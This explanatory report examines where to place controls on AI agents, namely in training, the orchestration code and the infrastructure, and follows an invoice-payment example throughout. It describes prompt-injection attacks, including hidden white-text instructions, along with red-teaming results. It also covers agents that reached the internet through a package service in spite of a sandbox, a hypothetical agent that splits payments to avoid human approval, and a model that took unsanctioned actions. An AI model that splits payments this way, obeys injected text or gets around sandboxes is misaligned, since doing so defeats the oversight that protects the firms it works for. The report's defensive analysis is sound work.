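# Where to place controls on AI agents: in the model, the orchestration code or the network

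## What are the three places where an AI agent can be controlled?

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as running code, sending email or making payments, in pursuit of a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent plans a step, acts, reads the result and plans again until it finishes the task or needs a person to decide something. Firms now give agents jobs that carry real authority, and there are three places to put controls on them. A developer can train restraint into the model, whoever builds the agent can write rules into the software around the model, or someone can place a check on the systems that the agent's actions have to pass through, such as a company network or a bank.

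The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that the word "agent" has no settled definition. Official usage is close to the definition above. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software that equips the model with tools" in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026).

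### Weights, framework and infrastructure

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. "Control in the weights" therefore means control by training, such as training a model to decline fraud or to ask before acting. This control stays with the model wherever it is used, but it is hard to inspect because nobody can open the file of weights and find the rule.

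The framework is the orchestration code around the model, which engineers also call the harness or scaffold. A language model only produces text, and the framework turns that text into actions. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, describes a cycle in which the code assembles a prompt, calls the model, checks the reply for a tool request, applies its permission rules, runs the tool, and adds the result to the session before the next call. The permission rules determine when a proposed action may become a real one, which Liu treats as the central question at this point in the cycle.

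The infrastructure layer, or "the network" in a broad sense, is everything outside the agent's own software that its actions must pass through. It includes the sandbox (an isolated computing environment that limits what code inside it can reach), the gateway that filters traffic, the cloud host, the websites the agent visits and the payment network. Some parts are chokepoints that many agents' actions pass through, so someone can see or stop those actions there.

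In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare a similar division to road safety. Driver training changes the driver, while traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras change the road. Their term "agent infrastructure" covers less than the infrastructure layer because it excludes the cloud computing and memory systems that keep an agent running.

Other sources divide agents differently. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* names four components (model, harness, tools and environment), and Liu counts the choice of sandbox among the harness's design decisions. Anthropic's Managed Agents service is an example of the division between framework and infrastructure. The company's engineers describe separating the harness, which calls the model and routes its tool requests, from the sandbox, where the model runs code and edits files.

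### One payment, followed to the bank

Suppose a firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, matches each to a purchase order and instructs the bank to pay. An invoice for €48,200 comes in from a regular supplier of packaging, with a note saying that the supplier has changed banks. The note is forged, and the new account belongs to a thief. Criminals often pose as a trusted contact by email, a fraud known as business email compromise. IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, puts losses to it at $3 billion for 2025.

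The framework sends the model the invoice, the purchase order and the firm's instructions. Training can stop the fraud at this point. Anthropic, for instance, includes ambiguous situations in Claude's training and rewards the model for pausing instead of assuming. A model with that habit might ask a clerk to telephone the supplier. If the model misses the warning sign, it replies with a request to use the payment tool, but no money has moved yet because the request is only text giving an amount, a name and an account number.

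The framework then runs its permission check. The firm may have written one rule that compares the account number with its supplier file, and another that holds any payment above €10,000 until a person approves it. Either rule would catch this invoice, though the second works only if the person checks the payment properly before approving it.

If the request passes, the payment tool runs inside a sandbox that can connect only to a gateway. The gateway stores the bank password, so the agent never holds it, and adds it only to payments that meet the gateway's own policy. That policy might allow transfers only to a fixed list of accounts and cap the daily total. The thief's account is not on the list, so the payment fails even though the model and the framework both allowed it.

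The bank can also check the payee. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) says that for transfers in euro, the payer's bank must offer to ask the payee's bank whether the name fits the account. The result can be a match, a close match, no match, or verification not possible. If a thief put their own account number on an invoice in the supplier's name, the result would probably be "no match". But the payer receiving that result here is software, so the firm still needs a rule for what happens next. The check also won't catch a thief who invoices in the name of a company they own, because the name and account agree.

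Each layer further from the model has less context. The model can read the whole invoice, including the odd note about a new bank. The gateway handles only an amount and a destination, and the bank can't tell whether any packaging arrived. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, calls this a semantic gap, meaning that people state a policy at one level of abstraction and machines have to enforce it at another. The advantage of the outer layers is that a persuasive email has no effect on them.

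### Shaping what an agent tries, limiting what it can do

That exchange is the main idea in NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, published in August 2026. The post describes five layers: the packaged product, software that coordinates several harnesses, the harness itself, a "secure runtime" that holds identity, credentials and policy, and the systems that serve the model. It separates prompts, model safeguards and harness logic, which shape what an agent is likely to try, from the runtime, which limits what the agent can do. The runtime always returns the same decision for the same request under the same policy. NVIDIA considers both kinds of control necessary but only the runtime "authoritative."

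NVIDIA has a commercial interest in that verdict. The only example of a secure runtime on its map is its own OpenShell, which Digital Watch's *NVIDIA introduces infrastructure-level security model for autonomous AI agents* describes as part of the NVIDIA Agent Toolkit. But other sources draw a similar distinction. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) says that prompting makes bad sequences of actions less likely but does not strictly prevent them. The Frontier Model Forum also contrasts the hard-to-predict failures of models and harnesses with the deterministic controls available in the execution environment.

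A framework can hold both controls that shape an agent's behaviour and controls that limit it, although NVIDIA's map puts it wholly on the shaping side. NVIDIA's reason is that developers now build harnesses to be modified, with core behaviours that users can swap like plugins, and such a layer cannot guard against its own modification. If the €10,000 rule is a sentence in the prompt, it is one more piece of text for the model to weigh, and the model may misread it. A few lines of code can instead compare two numbers and stop the payment whatever the model has written. The coded rule is a real limit as long as the agent cannot edit the code or reach the bank by another route. An agent that can run commands on the same machine as its framework may be able to do both.

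Limits have a weakness too, as NVIDIA acknowledges, because the policy they enforce can be wrong. If the thief had got the new account onto the approved list a month earlier, the gateway would have paid it every time.

Three long-standing ideas in computer security describe what a good limit requires. A *reference monitor* is a component that checks every requested action against a policy and that the agent cannot bypass or alter. According to *Rationale Behind the Evaluation Classes*, the concept comes from a report that James P. Anderson & Co. wrote for the US Air Force in 1972. An entry in NIST's catalogue of security controls, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, adds that the monitor must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out the other two ideas. *Least privilege* gives every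 program only the access its job needs, so the invoice agent can pay approved suppliers but cannot add one or open the payroll. *Complete mediation* means "every access to every object must be checked for authority".

Complete mediation is easy to get wrong. If the invoice agent can also open a browser in which someone has saved the bank password, it can bypass the gateway. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a version of this problem in OpenAI's internal evaluations. The sandboxes blocked direct internet connections but let agents fetch software packages from a shared service, and the agents used that service to reach the internet.

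### Who can change the control

Someone can know where a control runs without knowing who is responsible for it. The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility among model developers, deployers (the people or organisations that set up and run an agent), suppliers of tools and harnesses, third parties such as merchants and websites, and users. For the invoice agent, the division might look like this.

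| Control | Where it runs | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained caution about new bank details | Weights | The model's developer; also the firm, if it can download and retrain the weights |
| "Hold payments over €10,000", written in the prompt | Framework | The firm |
| The same rule, written in code | Framework | The firm, starting from the supplier's defaults |
| Approved accounts and daily cap | Infrastructure (gateway) | The firm, even if it rents the gateway |
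| Check of name against account | Infrastructure (bank) | The bank runs it; the firm may be able to decline it |

A gateway run by the deployer restrains the model for as long as the deployer wants, but it does not restrain the deployer. Suppose the firm's owner wants the agent to pay sham invoices from a shell company, to hide money from the tax authorities. The owner adds the shell company to the supplier file, approves the large payments in person and puts the account on the gateway's list. The payments then go through with every check working as designed.

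Only controls held by others might still constrain the owner. These are the model's training, if a separate developer controls the weights, and the bank's checks. But payers who are not consumers may waive the bank's payee check, according to Siebrecht, writing for PwC Legal Germany, so a deployer may be able to switch off a control even when a third party runs it.

Splitting authority helps against a single wrongdoer. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended mechanisms that need two keys, held by different people or organisations, so that no single breach of trust is enough to defeat them. A firm that requires two managers to approve each new supplier has some protection against one crooked manager. If the whole firm is crooked, someone outside it has to hold one of the keys. That takes coordination, and Chan and colleagues expect infrastructure shared between organisations to be harder to adopt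 than infrastructure inside one, because different parties may use incompatible protocols. Banks have an advantage here because they had shared systems long before agents arrived.

### Three tests for any control

A control can therefore work well against one danger but be useless against another, so it makes sense to test each layer separately on three points.

*Does it hold if the model is misaligned?* A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer and deployer did not intend. For example, training might have rewarded the invoice agent for clearing its queue quickly. Because payments over €10,000 wait for a human, the agent might split the €48,200 into five transfers of €9,640, even though no outsider has interfered with it. NIST separates attacks from the risk that uncompromised models will game their specifications or pursue misaligned objectives.

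*Does it hold if the deployer misuses the agent?* Misuse means deliberately using an agent to cause harm, as the owner with the shell company does. Much of the guidance on agent security is of little help here because it assumes an honest deployer. NIST's request excludes comments on the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, and the Frontier Model Forum limits its brief to agents that are "benignly deployed". A control rated highly in that guidance may therefore never have been assessed against deliberate misuse by the deployer.

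To require a control, a regulator or standards body needs someone to impose the duty on and a way to check that the control is present and working. Controls in agent frameworks look hard to check. Liu compared more than a dozen agent systems and found that they differ most in features that are invisible from outside, such as how many permission layers apply to each use of a tool.

In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, a third party steers the agent through instructions hidden in material it reads. It differs from misalignment because the model need not have a bad aim, and from misuse because the firm is the victim. For example, a hijacker could put white text on an invoice's white background, telling the agent to ignore the supplier file and pay a given account. This can work because current agents generally combine the developer's instructions and outside data into a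 single input, as NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains. The forged note about the new bank account, by contrast, was plain deception that could have fooled a human clerk. Usage varies, and the Frontier Model Forum's phrase "misaligned agent actions" also covers hijacked agents.

The defences partly overlap. A reference monitor blocks a forbidden payment whatever led the model to propose it, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies its requirements to manipulation, error and misaligned objectives alike. But a filter that scans incoming invoices for hidden commands does not stop a model that splits payments unprompted or an owner who wants the shell company paid. Good results against hijackers are therefore weak evidence that a control would work against such a model or owner.

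## How well does control trained into the model work?

The first and longest stage of a language model's training teaches it to continue text. After that stage, it will continue a request for help with fraud about as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers then add restraint through further training that makes some responses more likely and others less likely.

### From a written rule to a habit

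Training control into a model usually starts with a document that sets out how the model should behave. OpenAI calls its version a model specification and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. These documents mix firm prohibitions with general advice on judgement. Under Claude's constitution, for example, the model should behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

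The document affects the weights only if it is turned into training data. People or another model can write responses that follow it, or a model can grade responses against it. The weights then hold the tendencies those examples produced, so how well the model follows a rule such as "ask before doing something irreversible" depends on the examples that taught it.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The developer also trains it to answer harmless requests that look similar, because a model that sees only harmful examples learns to refuse anything on the topic. Tests use both kinds of request too. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards around it. In their system card (the testing report a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic describes giving a coding agent 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive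 but permitted ones, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities. Testers ran each request ten times with the extra safeguards off. The model refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones, compared with 83.6% and 99.7% for Claude Opus 5.

That looks like a trade-off, and a later model shows the same pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped with permitted security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often.

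Refusal also seems weaker when the model is acting than when it is talking. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a harmless response to 99.71% of harmful requests in general tests, but as a coding agent refused only 84.3% of malicious requests, up from 66.6% for the previous Haiku. The tests used different requests, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a firm that relied on the first would badly underestimate how often its agent fails to refuse.

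Reinforcement learning teaches restraint through practice. The model attempts a task many times in a simulated environment with tools, a grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The invoice agent from the previous section could practise on thousands of invented invoices and lose points whenever it paid into a changed account without asking a clerk. A lot depends on what the grader measures, because one that counts only cleared invoices rewards the agent for paying without asking.

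Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model is much less likely than the company's other recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or overstep its boundaries. An earlier model, Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a British government test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### Ranking the voices in the prompt

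An agent reads a single text that combines the deployer's system prompt, the user's request, and material from tools, such as web pages, files and emails that strangers may have written. Developers train models to rank these sources in an instruction hierarchy. The system prompt comes first and the user second, while text from tools counts as information and has no authority of its own. Developers train the model on examples in which the sources conflict and reward it for following the higher-ranked one.

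Older kinds of software separate commands from data more strictly than language models do. A database can accept a customer's name through a channel whose contents are never run as commands, whatever the customer types. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* finds no such separation in language models and describes the instruction hierarchy as "probabilistic at best". Training teaches the model to respect the labels on each piece of text but doesn't guarantee that it will.

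Training a model to ignore every instruction in the text its tools return would make it less useful. An ordinary invoice contains instructions, such as "quote reference 4471 with your payment", that the agent should follow. The model has to learn to judge which instructions a supplier is entitled to give.

The hierarchy also does little against the forged note about a new bank account, because the note gives the agent no orders. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts such false data in a separate category from injected instructions, and its examples include false values for financial parameters. To catch the note, the model has to treat the claim itself as suspect, and ranking sources correctly won't make it do that.

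### What only the model can judge

Training is still the only control that can act on what a text means. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sorts a user's email and marks a message about a contract deadline as read, so the user misses the deadline. The agent needs permission to mark messages as read, so a rule about permissions would allow this. Preventing it requires understanding that this message matters to this user.

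A model that uses judgement can also answer part of a request. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user asked for a scene in a novel that involved a deceptive phone call about polling places. Mythos 5.1 engaged with the scene but declined to write the caller's script, which would have worked just as well outside the novel. The model was less consistent in the same tests when it was asked repeatedly for a list of supporters with invented identities. It kept declining, but in one refusal it described how someone could put such a list together.

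A well-trained model can handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for. Suppose a supplier goes bankrupt and a court-appointed liquidator asks for payment into a different account. The request may well be genuine, but the firm's rules probably don't cover liquidators. A coded check on account numbers would block the payment regardless of the reason for the change. A well-trained model could explain the problem to a clerk and suggest how to confirm the liquidator's appointment.

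A model keeps its trained behaviour even in a framework whose builder forgot to add permission checks, which is useful because many deployers are not security experts. But the behaviour isn't identical in every setting. Pogorelec reports that Haiku 5.5 did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about weapons when testers accessed it directly, without a system prompt. Anyone who can download a model's weights can also try to train the restraint out, though developers can make that harder by filtering dangerous material from the training data.

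### Small failure rates and many actions

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and software then picks one. Training shifts those probabilities but rarely reduces any to zero, so a model can refuse a request nine times and accept it on the tenth. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had already succeeded, many failed the second time against the same model.

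Engineers can remove the randomness by always picking the most likely text. The model then gives the same answer each time it gets exactly the same input, but a slightly different email may still get a different answer. Developers can't test every possible email in advance, so they can only measure how often the control works on a sample.

Even a low rate matters for an agent that acts all day. Let *p* be the chance that the agent breaks a rule on any one action. The chance that it keeps the rule on that action is 1 − *p*. If the actions are independent, the chance that it keeps the rule *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one failure is

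1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the agent has a 0.1% chance of failing on each invoice (*p*) and handles 1,000 invoices (*n*), it has about a 63% chance of failing at least once. A firm that handles 50 invoices a day would reach 1,000 in 20 working days.

| Chance of failure per action | Over 100 actions | Over 1,000 actions | Over 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
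| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To keep the chance of any failure below 1% over those 1,000 invoices, the firm would need an agent that fails about once in 100,000 actions.

This calculation is weak because it assumes that errors are independent. The same weights produce every decision, so an agent that misreads one supplier's invoice will probably misread that supplier's next one. Test results show such clustering. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong hijacking attacks on that model have a success rate of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rate would be about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The actual rate rises more slowly because the model resists repeated attacks in some situations and gives way early in others.

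The same pattern is clearer in a harder test of Fable 5.1. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 9.26% of the attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded in every scenario, but in nine scenarios none did.

For a given average failure rate, clustering makes a record with no failures more likely than the formula suggests, but it also means that failures arrive in batches. In an example from Anthropic's card, one malicious email is sent to a thousand inboxes, and if the attack works, it can compromise every agent that summarises the email. For the firm, "one failure in a thousand" might mean a stray payment every month, or none for two years and then many in a row to the same thief.

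The formula's result also depends on which rate is used. A hijacking rate applies only to hostile material, so multiplying it by every invoice the firm receives would overstate the danger. A rate measured on ordinary invoices would understate it, because a thief can choose what to send and may have practised on the same model first.

### A public contest to hijack agents

The best public evidence on hijacking comes from a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with backing from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped with the method of analysis. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, report the results. Some of the companies under test therefore helped write the paper, but the contestants did not know which model they were attacking.

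The organisers built 41 scenarios. The agent used specialised tools (for finance or health care, for example) in 18 of them, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer screen with mouse and keyboard in eight. Each scenario gave the agent an innocent task and let the attacker write part of one outside source, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, the attacker had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action, which a program checked in nearly all scenarios. The agent's final message to the user also had to meet set criteria, which always included hiding what had happened, because users tend to read only that message.

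In a three-week red-teaming competition, 464 people made 271,588 attacks on 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Every model failed at least once, a result CAISI also stresses in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 37.

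Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single-turn attack. Contestants could read the agent's whole conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for, while a real attacker would have to guess both. Most models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to hijack. In a later comparison using saved attacks, 35% succeeded against Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% with it.

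The headline rates, though, understate the risk to a firm's money because they leave out attacks in which the agent did the harmful thing but failed to hide it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and the most robust models did so in 1% to 3%. If the agent admits the action afterwards, that helps the firm investigate, but the payment may already have gone.

The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with little sign that contestants were running out of ideas. Attacks also carried over from one model to another. Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but attacks that beat the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A firm that uses one company's model to check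 another's therefore can't assume that the two will fail independently.

Robustness depended more on how a developer trained its models than on how capable they were. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Across all 13 models, the link between capability and robustness was weak and statistically insignificant. This suggests that developers can improve robustness without waiting for more capable models.

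### Are models getting harder to hijack?

The improvement on known attacks is large. Gray Swan has turned the contest into a recurring event, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. The company selected 1,804 attacks from the first two quarters' rounds, choosing those that transferred well between models. According to Anthropic's card, an attacker using these attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. The success rate after fifteen attempts was 9.2% for the best model from another developer and between 24% and 53% for most other developers' models.

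Safety classifiers passed 23% of the Fable 5.1 runs to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the Fable 5.1 result partly reflects how Opus 4.8 behaved. This seems to have made little difference, since the two models failed at almost the same rate. A more important limitation of the figures is that nobody had designed these attacks to beat Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports results only for models that the contestants had not targeted, which makes the comparison fairer because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse.

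Fixed sets of attacks also go out of date. The Decoder, citing the Opus 5 system card, reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts. The later Fable 5.1 card gives 4.8% for Opus 5, on a version of the test with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, run under somewhat different conditions. The earlier figure was accurate for the older test, but a buyer who relied on it would have expected less than half the success rate measured on the newer one.

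Results differ for adaptive attackers, which learn from each failure. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, trains on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, and testers then run it against newer ones. The table shows its results alongside those for the fixed attacks. The "probes" in the last column are software that checks incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it.

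| Model, with reasoning on | Fixed attacks: success within 15 attempts | Adaptive attacks on coding: success per attempt | Coding scenarios broken, of 40 | Adaptive success with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 | 2.05% |
| Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 | 0.39% |
| Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 | 2.42% |

Fable 5.1 does best against fixed attacks but much worse than Opus 5 against the adaptive attacker. The fixed set covers more than coding, but the contrast is even greater within coding alone, where the fixed attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 within fifteen attempts only 0.3% of the time. Against Claude Sonnet 5, a less powerful model, 0.3% of the adaptive attempts succeeded. Anthropic points out that the test favours the attacker, who practises on the same scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker would risk detection. Even so, a ranking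 that reverses with the type of attack is a poor basis for choosing a model.

Results also vary with the job. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attacks in a coding environment. When the agent worked through a graphical screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The later Opus 4.8 did not repeat the perfect coding score. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of coding attempts against it.

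OpenAI's figures show a similar gap between types of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of the model, failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat. For instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, average failure rates across the three versions ranged from 2.94% to 3.77%. The instruction hierarchy matters most in the second case, which the invoice agent faces every day.

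In Anthropic's browser tests, the success rate of attacks against Opus 5 fell to zero across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder, but the model was running inside Anthropic's own software, which adds protections. Anthropic says in the Fable 5.1 card that its browser attacks, first developed against an older model, still succeed against more recent ones when those protections are off. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

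*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. It points out that attackers kept evading defences during years of research into making image-recognition models robust, and that the same has happened so far with language models. A new way of training could prove the conjecture wrong, but the adaptive results of 2026 give a firm little reason to rely on that to protect its bank account, because a thief needs only one invoice to succeed.

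Lower attack success rates are still useful because they make attacks harder and leave fewer for other controls to catch. But much of the recent gain comes from outside the model's weights. Probes cut the adaptive attacker's success by nearly four-fifths against Fable 5.1 and by slightly more against Opus 5.

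## What can the orchestration code guarantee?

Training makes a model less likely to make a bad request, but the orchestration code controls what happens to the request. Because that code is ordinary software, it can block the same request every time.

The orchestration code's simplest controls are tool permissions. For each tool, the developer sets whether the model may use it freely, only with a person's approval, or not at all. Scope settings can limit a tool further, for instance to one folder. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products. As of April 2026, 16 had scope settings, 15 asked for approval during a job and 14 let users write policies. But these policies are often natural-language files that the model reads and is supposed to follow. Wang and colleagues think this is no better than asking the agent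 to promise to behave.

A policy engine compares each proposed tool call with written rules and returns "allow" or "block". In AgentSpec, a developer writes rules that pair a trigger, such as a payment request, with a condition. Progent generates a new least-privilege policy for each job from the user's request and applies it to every later tool call (*Evolution Under Fire*, 2026). FORGE also records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action, so its rules can refer to that history (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026).

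In a small test of FORGE, an agent running GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise a document containing hidden instructions to leak secret files. The agent sent out the files in all five trials when only a prompt told it not to leak data, and in none when a coded rule was in place.

### One rule, two payments

Suppose the firm with the invoice agent wants to pay suppliers only into accounts that a clerk has entered for them. FORGE's policies use Datalog, a language for querying databases, in which the rule could look like this:

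```
Deny(p) :- Payment(p), not AccountOnFile(p).
AccountOnFile(p) :- Supplier(p, s), Account(p, n), EnteredByClerk(s, n).
```

The first line blocks action *p* if it is a payment and its account is not on file. The second line counts an account as on file if the payment names supplier *s* and account *n*, and a clerk entered *n* for *s*. The table shows the rule applied to two invoices, assuming payments go ahead unless a rule blocks them.

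| Step | Ordinary invoice | Invoice with the forged note |
|---|---|---|
| The model's request | Pay the packaging supplier €3,150, account ending 20 | Pay the packaging supplier €48,200, account ending 77 |
| Facts the monitor collects | A clerk entered account 20 for this supplier | A clerk entered account 20, and nobody entered account 77 |
| Result of the rule | The account is on file, so no denial | The account is not on file, so denial |
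| What the framework does | Runs the payment tool | Returns the reason to the model, which can ask a clerk |

This works even if the model doesn't notice the forgery. The condition about the clerk matters because, if the agent can edit the supplier file, the note might lead it to update the account number there before paying. A rule that only looked up the number would then allow the payment. FORGE can trace the new entry back to an email through any number of intermediate steps, so a rule can reject entries that came from an email.

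### Conditions on the guarantee

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action their policy denies will never run, provided that every action passes through the monitor and the monitor receives true facts. FORGE intercepts actions at chosen points in the framework's code, so it misses a network connection that the agent's own code opens directly. A thief who phones the clerk and talks them into entering the new account will also get past the rule, because the monitor then receives a false fact.

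The agent must also be unable to alter the monitor or its policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as a possible attacker of the monitor, just as an operating system has to withstand hostile programs. And the policy has to express what the firm intended.

Small engineering choices can also weaken the guarantee. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested checks that "fail open", meaning that the tool call goes ahead if a check crashes. They chose this so that bugs in the checks would not block legitimate work. For bank transfers, a firm would probably want a crashed check to block the call.

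Even when every condition holds, the guarantee is only that certain things won't happen. It doesn't ensure that the real supplier gets paid.

### What a check before the action can enforce

Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor like this, which watches a program and can stop it, can enforce only *safety properties*, such as "Never pay an account that is not on file." A run that breaks such a rule does so at a definite point, and nothing that happens later can undo the breach.

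*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the theory to agents, with the monitor as a gate that must decide whether to allow an irreversible action before it happens. The gate can stop every violation without ever interfering with a run that follows the rule only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can always tell, from what it remembers, whether the run is still within the rule. The result also assumes that the gate can check the relevant facts without error.

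A spending cap meets these requirements. Let *s* be the total already paid to a supplier today, *v* the new payment and *c* the cap. The gate allows the payment if

*s* + *v* ≤ *c*,

and then adds *v* to *s*. With a cap of €10,000, this catches the agent that splits €48,200 into five transfers of €9,640. The first transfer passes, but the second would bring the total to €19,280, so the gate stops it. An agent that made one transfer a day would still get through, because the count restarts each morning.

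By contrast, no gate of this kind can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". Blocking a payment could interrupt a run that would have followed the rule, since the confirmation may come later. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation comes, it can't take the money back. A more powerful monitor, called an edit automaton, can hold the payment in a queue until the confirmation arrives. The firm could also require confirmation before payment, which turns the rule into a safety property.

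Rules about meaning are harder to enforce. For a rule such as "never email personal data to an unapproved recipient", something has to decide whether a message contains personal data. In practice a model does this, and it makes mistakes, so the firm can only choose a balance between missed violations and false alarms. Ray proves that no extra software working from the same information can improve on the best available balance. Error rates measured on old recordings may also be misleading, because a blocked agent will try something else.

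### Do the checks stop agents finishing their work?

Reddy and colleagues found that checks can help. They used the airline section of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The benchmark's booking tools will carry out any well-formed request, even a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of its failures, an agent using GPT-4o-mini left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error.

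The researchers added four small programs that read the database and check each proposed change against a policy rule. Over 50 tasks with five attempts each, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

Nearly all of the gain came from one check, on whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. It fired 161 times and was right every time. Another of the four checks was right only 5% of the time, so a firm needs to audit each one separately. The checks added little in the benchmark's retail section, where the tools already refuse forbidden changes.

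FORGE's results on the same benchmark fit this pattern. The average success rate of three stronger models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks, but only from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. One of the three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly worse on airline tasks with FORGE. The monitor itself typically took less than a millisecond to decide.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, describes a much worse outcome in one study on an earlier version of the benchmark. Checks blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax" and caution that it rests on a single study. It conflicts with the airline results, and the most likely explanation is that a check helps when the agent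 has a permitted way to finish the job, such as asking a clerk about an invoice, and the refusal message tells the agent about it.

### Labels that follow the data

Some rules depend on where information came from. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and passes them on to anything the agent produces from that data. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announces an experimental version, called FIDES, in the company's Agent Framework. One label records whether content is trusted, and another how confidential it is. When the agent combines pieces of content, the result takes the most restrictive label of each kind.

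Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports on a public website. One report contains a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords and post it as a comment. If the model follows the instruction, it can still open the file, but from then on the session carries the label "private". The comment tool accepts only public content, so the framework blocks the post or asks a person.

In April 2026, a month before Microsoft's announcement, Wang and colleagues found no product that offered such labels. Microsoft's new feature has a risky default. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the feature treats data from that tool as trusted and public.

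A strict rule against paying after reading untrusted content would stop the invoice agent from making any payments, because all its invoices arrive by email from outsiders and are therefore untrusted. Labels also become less useful over a long job. A language model mixes everything it reads, so the framework has to assume that each output carries the labels of all the inputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the result "label explosion", where every piece of data soon carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

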